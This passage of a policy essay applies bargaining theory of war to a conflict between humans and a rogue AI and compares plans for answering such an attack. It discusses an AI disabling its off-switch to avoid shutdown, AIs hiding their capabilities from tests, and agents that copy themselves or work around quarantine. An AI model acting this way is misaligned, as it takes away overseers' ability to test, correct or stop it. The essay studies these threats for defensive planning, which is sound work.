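The AI could try to prevent a war by offering humans more now, but this may not be enough if much of the prize lies in the future. Suppose the prize is 100 a year for ten years, a war would inflict a one-time loss of 100 on each side, and the AI's chance of winning rises from 40 to 90 per cent after the first year. Fighting immediately is worth 500 to humans, which is 60 per cent of 1,000, minus the loss of 100. If they wait, the AI could expect 710 from a war over the remaining 900, so it would leave humans at most 190. Even if the AI gives them the full 100 in the first year, they would get no more than 290 in total, less than the 500 they could expect from fighting immediately. If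 the prize lasted only two years, the same concession would keep the peace.

Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several causes of war that seem different. Goldstein expects large shifts because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may increasingly improve themselves. Powell adds that even without a shift, a state may have a motive for war because deterring an opponent forever may take more resources than trying to eliminate it. This motive would be strong for a government that had to guard every power station against an AI that could wait a long time to attack.

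Some concessions, such as a right to improve itself, would make the AI stronger. Baliga and Sjöström call this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to keep the peace. They show that one side can keep the peace by making small concessions over time if the other's strength grows smoothly with its resources and both can keep short-term promises. This fails if a single concession suddenly makes the rival much stronger. Giving an AI some extra computer chips might be safe, but letting it copy itself onto outside computers probably would not be.

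The off-switch creates the same problem in reverse, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns one unit of reward per step, values each later step 1 per cent less than the one before, and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at every step. Cooperation is worth about 50 units to the AI, while disabling the switch is worth 99 minus whatever it loses in the takeover. An AI with no objection to harming people would therefore rebel unless it lost more than about 49 units by doing so.

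Saklakov proves that if an AI has nothing to lose by confronting humans, no stable peace exists, because rational humans would expect the confrontation and try to shut the AI down first. But he assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that humans cannot offer the AI anything, such as a lower chance of shutdown. Under the bargaining model, both sides might like such an offer. The AI would still have to believe that humans would keep their word the next time it frightened them.

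#### They have no obvious place to stop

Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war escalates. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do, in what game theorists call a stag hunt.

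The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies solve this problem with focal points, conspicuous lines that both sides recognise without discussing them. A coast, a river, or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point. Many depend on symmetry, as when a country spares enemy cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own.

An AI may have no cities, civilians or borders, and any AI system might be able to fight. An AI would gain nothing from a ban on biological weapons, which cannot hurt it. The data centres it runs on may be in human cities, so humans could not bomb them without endangering their own people. Goldstein fears that a war could become total even if neither side wanted that.

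Fearon doubts that a stag hunt would cause much trouble by itself, since two states could easily solve it by talking. An AI that could talk might likewise agree to spare hospitals as long as humans left certain data centres running. The lack of symmetry is therefore less of an obstacle than Goldstein suggests, provided the AI communicates and has something to lose.

### Proposed remedies

To reduce disagreement about strength, Goldstein wants better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how models work, and wargames. He also wants developers to build AI systems that weigh evidence as people do. To prevent power shifts, he would cap the growth of AI abilities and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems.

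His ideas for creating focal points are more unusual. Developers could keep civilian and military AIs separate, or governments could give AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Humans could also publish a "price list", an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, showing which group of computers they would destroy if AIs destroyed a given city. Finally, he suggests giving AIs property and contract rights, so that they would profit from trade with humans, and a role in democratic politics, because democracies have rarely fought one another. That record comes entirely from human states, so it is weak evidence about AIs.

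Some of these remedies conflict. A territory would give both sides a border to respect, but it would also give the AIs a base where they could grow stronger. Goldstein wants AIs to resemble humans so that the two sides understand each other, yet he also suggests making AIs very different from one another so that they find it hard to unite.

Testing AIs' capabilities also conflicts with capping them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans who would halt any AI they knew was highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and concealment is easy enough, all of them hide their abilities, including those that care about people. Humans then learn nothing about strength from the tests, and an AI that hides its abilities is not necessarily hostile. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

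### Testing the model on an AI adversary

#### A much stronger AI

Even when one side is far stronger, there can be a deal that both sides prefer to war, though it can amount to surrender for the weaker side. Suppose 100 units are at stake, and an AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning them and would lose only 1 unit to the fighting itself. It would expect 98 units from war, so humans could get at most 2 from a deal. They would expect even less from a war.

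Mohseni finds that such a deal, even if peaceful, can leave humans worse off than if they had never met the AI. Humans can prevent this only if the AI needs something from them, or if they can impose losses on it that are large compared with what it can produce. Otherwise they depend on the AI caring about them. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI will need humans less as it improves, and accepts that an AI that wants nothing humans have might leave them alone.

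As the gap in power grows, the model predicts capitulation instead of war. An AI could take control of a country this way without a battle. The datasets would record no war, and lawyers would probably find no armed conflict, although the result might be worse than most wars.

#### An AI without stable goals or a single will

Fearon says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject. Even human governments may not be rational, unitary actors. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) argues that the American and Iraqi governments both deluded themselves before the 2003 Iraq War, and that scholars need a theory of war based on how leaders actually behave. Debs and Monteiro reply that uncertainty about a coming shift in power can explain the same war without assuming irrationality.

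AI systems may fit the description even less well. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks many times and measured how much of their error varied between attempts. This share grew the longer the models reasoned or acted. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but no more consistent, and sometimes less, on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

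This is evidence, though not very strong, against Goldstein's assumption that AIs are goal-directed. The models date from 2025, and an agent that behaves differently on each attempt may still be persistent within a single attempt, as OpenAI's agents were at Hugging Face. The finding is more worrying for a lasting deal, because an AI might sincerely agree to a truce one day and pursue something else the next.

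Goldstein says his analysis covers a single powerful AI, a swarm of identical agents or a union of different ones, because the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players. But a deal has to bind everyone able to break it, so the makeup of the AI side matters more than he allows. Mohseni treats AI as a population of variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. In that population, the variants that leave nothing for humans spread unless somebody reliably detects and punishes them. A truce with most of a swarm might therefore last only until its less cooperative members had multiplied.

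Humans would also form more than one side. Mohseni also shows that if several identical groups of people can supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Governments that competed to host an AI's data centres could lose their bargaining power this way.

#### An AI that does not communicate

The agents in RAND's scenario communicate with nobody, but bargaining does not require words. Mohseni requires only that each side's actions affect the other. In Fearon's model of preventive war, one side takes what it wants and the other decides whether to fight.

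An analyst could therefore look for signs that silent agents respond to incentives. For example, defenders might delete every copy that attacks a hospital and leave the others alone. If surviving copies that used to attack hospitals stopped doing so, that would be better evidence than a fall in total attacks, which could result from the deletions alone.

Humans would find it hard to judge how much a silent AI was prepared to lose. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) makes a similar point about states that fight with machines. Such forces have "no skin in the game", so an enemy cannot tell whether a government uses them because they work well or because it is unwilling to risk its own people. An AI that can restore its copies risks even less. If the AI in the original example suffered no losses from war, the most it would concede to humans would fall from 70 to 60, and the range of possible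 deals would shrink by half.

### What the model adds to classification

Lake and Wan write in *Paradigm Shift* (2025) that bargaining theory has unified the study of interstate wars, civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism by explaining all of them as failures to reach a deal. That shared explanation is useful, but it is almost no help in classifying wars. The calculations above are the same whether the AI governs a state, leads a rebellion or runs on stolen computers. Goldstein's own distinction between interstate and civil war depends on whether the AIs have a state, which cannot be determined from the model.

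The category does affect how easily a war can end. Baliga and Sjöström note that states can make peace and keep their armies, while rebels usually have to disarm. Disarming makes the government stronger and leaves the rebels dependent on its promises. AIs fighting inside a state would be in the rebels' position, because humans would surely insist on being able to switch them off. AIs with their own territory could keep some defenses. This is an argument for Goldstein's AI state, though few governments would probably accept the argument.

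Analysts can also use the model to distinguish an adversary that might accept a deal from one that people can only try to stop. To do so, analysts would need to find out whether the AI wants anything that humans can give or withhold, and whether one agent's promise would restrain the others. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players know neither, but they do know that the agents are seizing factories. This could make the agents stronger, which would give humans a reason to strike early. Under Goldstein's definition, however, the crisis would be a war only if the agents, or somebody behind them, had a goal.

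Power shifts could also lead to war before any AI escaped human control. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the theory to rival states and finds a significant risk that one would attack another to stop it from building a superintelligent AI it was close to completing. Lawyers would classify such a war as an ordinary international armed conflict. The model can explain why a government would strike before its rival became stronger, but most lawyers would say the government had no right to strike, because a future loss of power is not an armed attack.

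## Choosing a plan: insurgency, crime, accident or disaster

A government under attack would need a plan long before it knew whether the AI could keep a bargain. Officials would probably start from an existing plan for whatever the attack most resembled, such as an insurgency or an epidemic. A poor choice could waste the first days of the crisis.

In early 2025, RAND treated an AI with its own agency as a separate security problem. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee what could go wrong if companies built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. One country might gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that left its enemy unable to retaliate. Countries that made better use of AGI might overtake others. AGI might teach amateurs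 to build dangerous weapons, or the race to develop it might lead to war. The remaining problem was an AGI with its own agency, which might escape human control, cause unintended harm and resist attempts to switch it off.

This list distinguishes an AI adversary from a terrorist whom an AI has helped, but does not specify which agency should respond to either. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, also reports his warning that progress on one problem could make another worse. For instance, a rival government might see a military build-up against rogue AI as preparation for war against its own country.

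### Insurgency

In American military doctrine, insurgents use violence and subversion to take or undermine political control of a region. A planner who calls an AI an insurgent assumes that it has this aim, hides among civilians and will try to outlast the government. The armed forces usually lead the response to an insurgency, with help from police and intelligence agencies. They try to protect the population, win its support and cut the insurgents off from supplies and foreign sponsors.

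Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, use "insurgency" for some attacks by hijacked robots, which they sort by attacker and by damage. An individual might use robots to stalk or assault people, an organised group might run a terror campaign, and a hostile state might wage an insurgency or, at worst, general warfare. An attack with hijacked delivery vans could therefore be a crime, terrorism or an insurgency, depending on who hijacked them. The scheme has no category for an AI acting for nobody, although Vermeer and colleagues say elsewhere that a misaligned AGI could also start a "robotics insurgency".

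In an imagined attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks. Other vehicles block the highways, and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container traffic.

The insurgency label fits such an attack in some ways. Vermeer and colleagues call a hijacked robot an "insider threat" because it is already in the home or refinery when it becomes dangerous. Soldiers would depend on the owners of robots and computers to report machines that were behaving oddly, much as they depend on villagers to identify insurgents.

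But insurgents usually need supporters, which is why governments offer reforms, amnesties or a share of power. AI agents need electricity and computers, which reforms would not take away. A commander following a counterinsurgency manual might also spend days looking for leaders or a foreign sanctuary that did not exist. Even Vermeer and colleagues propose mainly civilian remedies. They want manufacturers to build robots for specific jobs, and suggest that regulators might allow software updates only by cable at authorised charging stations. They also want new oversight bodies, and cite those that made air travel safe as a precedent.

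### Terrorism

US law defines terrorism as dangerous crimes that appear intended to frighten civilians or change government policy. The FBI leads investigations inside the United States, and other agencies contribute surveillance, sanctions and asset freezes. Asset freezes could work against AI agents that rent computers, because the Treasury could order payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges to block their accounts. Freezes would not affect agents that run entirely on stolen machines.

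Investigators who expect terrorists also expect a message, but the agents in RAND's scenario send none. If a terrorist group falsely claimed responsibility, these investigators might believe it too readily. The broader label "non-state threat" does not imply a political motive, but it gives agencies little guidance on what to do.

### Cybercrime

A presidential directive of 2016 gave the FBI the lead in pursuing the people behind major cyberattacks and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in helping victims. Some police tools are fairly well suited to hostile software. In 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned American servers without first telling the owners. A similar order might let the FBI delete copies of an AI agent, even if it did not know who had released them.

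Such an order would not cover machines abroad, however, and a few hundred servers is small compared with the spread in RAND's scenario. Police also sometimes leave a criminal's machines running to collect evidence, which would give agents time to copy themselves. The threat of prison might make developers more careful, but it would probably not deter an agent that has already escaped. The crime label works best for small incidents like those of 2026, when the victims needed help with a break-in and the people running the agents could still stop them.

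### Industrial accident

A planner who treats the attack as an industrial accident assumes that nobody meant harm and that the AI belongs to a company that can help stop it. The company and its safety regulator lead the response. They shut the system down, find out what failed, and change the design or the rules.

In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to persist. He borrows the theory of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small failures in a complicated system can combine in ways its designers did not foresee. If the parts also depend closely on one another and events move quickly, operators have no time to work out what is going wrong. Jackson thinks AI agents will make such accidents more likely because they act fast and unpredictably, and because companies are adding them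 to systems that are already complicated.

An AI can cause a disaster without seeking control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a city loses some control if a faulty AI keeps interrupting its water supply, even though the AI gains none.

Calling a rogue AI's actions an accident keeps attention on the developer, but it becomes misleading once the AI can copy itself. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* compares a single rogue combat robot to an industrial accident because the robot would soon run out of fuel, ammunition or spare parts, limits that a cyber agent doesn't have.

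The agents in that paper begin as state weapons. It expects states to aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these is a cheap way to deter an enemy. A small country might build a "cyber dead hand" that retaliated automatically if an attack cut off its leaders. If such a weapon escaped during testing, "accident" would describe the escape but not the attacks that followed, since the agent would be doing what it was built to do. The government that built it would still have good reason to call the attacks an accident.

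### Epidemic or natural disaster

An epidemic plan is better suited to an agent that copies itself, and it does not require knowing the agent's goals. In an epidemic, health officials find infected people, isolate them and protect everyone else, and they measure success by falling infections. Cyber defenders could likewise isolate infected networks and repair the flaws that let the agent spread.

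*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* describes an agent that is active only occasionally and spreads again from any surviving copy, so defenders could never be sure they had removed it. Health officials are used to living with threats like this, but the public expects an army to win. The paper acknowledges that running one large model in pieces on distant machines would be slow and difficult, but it expects engineers to overcome this within a few years. It recommends decoy systems to trap the agent's copies, defensive AI to detect unusual behaviour, and manual controls for water and power. It also urges states not to give such weapons to proxy forces, and doubts that a treaty banning them would work because inspectors could not easily verify compliance.

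The comparison with an epidemic fails when the agent responds to the defenders. Unlike a virus, which mutates at random, an AI agent might read the quarantine rules and look for a way around them.

In a natural disaster, local and state emergency managers normally lead, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helps when a governor asks. They concentrate on rescuing people and restoring services. Jackson compares AI incidents to fires, which may burn out quickly or grow into a firestorm, and he proposes the equivalent of firebreaks. For example, a company might limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour, and a data centre might add a way to disconnect one customer without disconnecting the rest. Most of his measures work regardless of who or what caused the damage, which is especially useful when attribution is slow.

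Some of the work would be unfamiliar to emergency managers. After a blackout caused by AI, repair crews would have to stop the AI and remove false data from the power company's systems. Jackson points out that cutting off a data centre because it may be running a dangerous agent would be much more complicated than cutting the power to a burning building, and that unprepared officials might not know which machines to switch off.

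American disaster law also fits the case poorly. Under the Stafford Act, a "major disaster" is a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A blackout caused by AI agents might count only as an "emergency", for which the act limits federal aid to $5 million unless the president decides more is needed.

Jackson also argues that resilience could give a country a competitive advantage. In one example, a country that obtains advanced AI later than its rival but loses 5 per cent less to accidents eventually overtakes that rival. The figures are hypothetical, so they show only that this could happen. Jackson deliberately leaves out the most extreme cases, and preparations for frequent, moderate incidents might not be enough against a worldwide attack.

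### How governments describe the threat

*AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, lists "existential threat due to loss of control to rogue superintelligence" among national security risks. The report came out of a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa hosted by the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. The report gives its authors' views and is not Canadian government policy.

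Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five scenarios for 2030, one of which involves a superintelligent AI that nobody can control. To prevent that scenario, they propose that governments cooperate to block anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. The closest label for this plan is arms control. If prevention failed, officials would still need one of the other plans.

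The national policies that Jackson reviews use the language of regulation and emergency management. China's 2025 "AI+" policy calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and its 2026 five-year plan discusses a system for managing AI risks throughout a product's life. The 2025 American AI Action Plan emphasises testing advanced models for national security risks. The European Union's AI Act concentrates on safety and risk management. A 2025 code of practice under the act lists four systemic risks for developers to assess, including loss of control, which is close to the accident label.

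### For and against a military label

One objection to calling an AI adversary a military enemy is that doing so invites escalation. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers whether the United States could fight an AI that had spread worldwide by exploding nuclear warheads high above the Earth to create electromagnetic pulses. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary building materials might protect many of the AI's computers, while the power grid that people depend on could fail. Vermeer warns that the explosions would look to other countries exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike unless the United States had credibly explained its intentions.

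A military label can also draw attention away from the developer, because soldiers look for an enemy, while safety investigators ask who built the system and who ignored the warnings. Victims may also lose insurance payouts, since policies often exclude acts of war. After the NotPetya malware disabled computers at the drug company Merck in 2017, insurers cited this exclusion to avoid paying for losses that Merck put at $1.4 billion. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, but only after years of litigation. Insurers could have a stronger argument if a government declared war on an AI.

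Critics can also object that the label attributes hostility to software. If agents searching for spare computing power overloaded a hospital's network, a commander who expected an enemy might mistake this for a deliberate attack on civilians. The objection has limits, since some of OpenAI's agents worked together in 2026 on aims that nobody had given them. Planners should expect agents to adapt, but they need not assume that the agents are hostile.

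Defenders of a military label can reply that only defence organisations have the means to respond at scale. Police could not easily retake a factory defended by armed robots, and fire departments cannot disable servers abroad. Smith and colleagues report that in one run of RAND's exercise, players thought the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Armed forces have their own networks and practise working without civilian ones.

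Military planners have also begun to think about resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, an approach inspired by the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. But their strategy is meant for rival states, which a government can hope to deter. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI that surpasses human thinking to disrupt strategic thought immediately and totally, and calls for a new philosophy of war. If he is right, counterinsurgency manuals would be out of date too, so his argument gives planners little reason to start with one.

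The argument about means shows that governments may need military resources, not that they need a military label. In 2014 the United States sent nearly 3,000 troops to West Africa during the Ebola epidemic. They built treatment centres and trained health workers, while a civilian aid agency led the American response. The armed forces may also have less to offer than the argument suggests. Vermeer found no reliable way to stop a worldwide rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown or AI programs built to hunt other AIs. A civilian plan should still specify when the armed forces would take command, for instance if robots held territory by force or if good evidence showed that a state was directing the agents.

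### Two plans for the first 48 hours

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, officials would have to choose a plan a week before learning that nobody controls the attackers. They might proceed as follows.

| Time after the attack | Insurgency plan | Disaster plan |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 hours | The president puts a military commander in charge. Troops guard ports, power stations and data centres. | City and state emergency managers take charge. They order driverless vehicles off the roads and send generators to hospitals. |
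| 6 to 24 hours | Intelligence agencies look for leaders, bases and a foreign sponsor. | FEMA sends supplies. Engineers isolate infected networks and run water and power plants by hand. |
| 24 to 48 hours | Commanders prepare to strike the suspected sponsor and move forces towards it. | Officials restore the most urgent services and warn other states and countries about the infected machines. |

By the second day, officials following the insurgency plan would be under pressure to name an enemy. If they named China and moved forces towards Taiwan, they would learn five days later that they needed help from the government they had threatened. Officials following the disaster plan would have little to undo, because hospitals and water plants need the same protection whoever is attacking them.

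The disaster plan could still go badly wrong. Emergency managers often announce which areas will get their power back and when, and they coordinate by ordinary phone and email. Agents on those networks could read the schedule and attack each site as engineers repaired it. If the engineers restarted a water plant without first cleaning its computers, the agents might regain control of it.

Officials would also have trouble deciding what to protect first. RAND's players fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include food and finance. These categories are far too broad to help an engineer decide which pumping station to disconnect.

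Military habits would help with several of these problems. Soldiers keep their plans secret, carry their own radios and expect the other side to react. Emergency managers could adopt the same precautions without treating the attack as a war, and this looks like the best choice for the first two days. If China turned out to be responsible, however, the United States would have done little to discourage a second attack. The president could reduce that risk by quietly putting some forces on higher alert.

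RAND's exercise may have understated the case for a disaster plan, because the people most likely to run one may not have taken part. Smith and colleagues say they invited current officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies, but they do not mention inviting anyone from Homeland Security, which includes FEMA.
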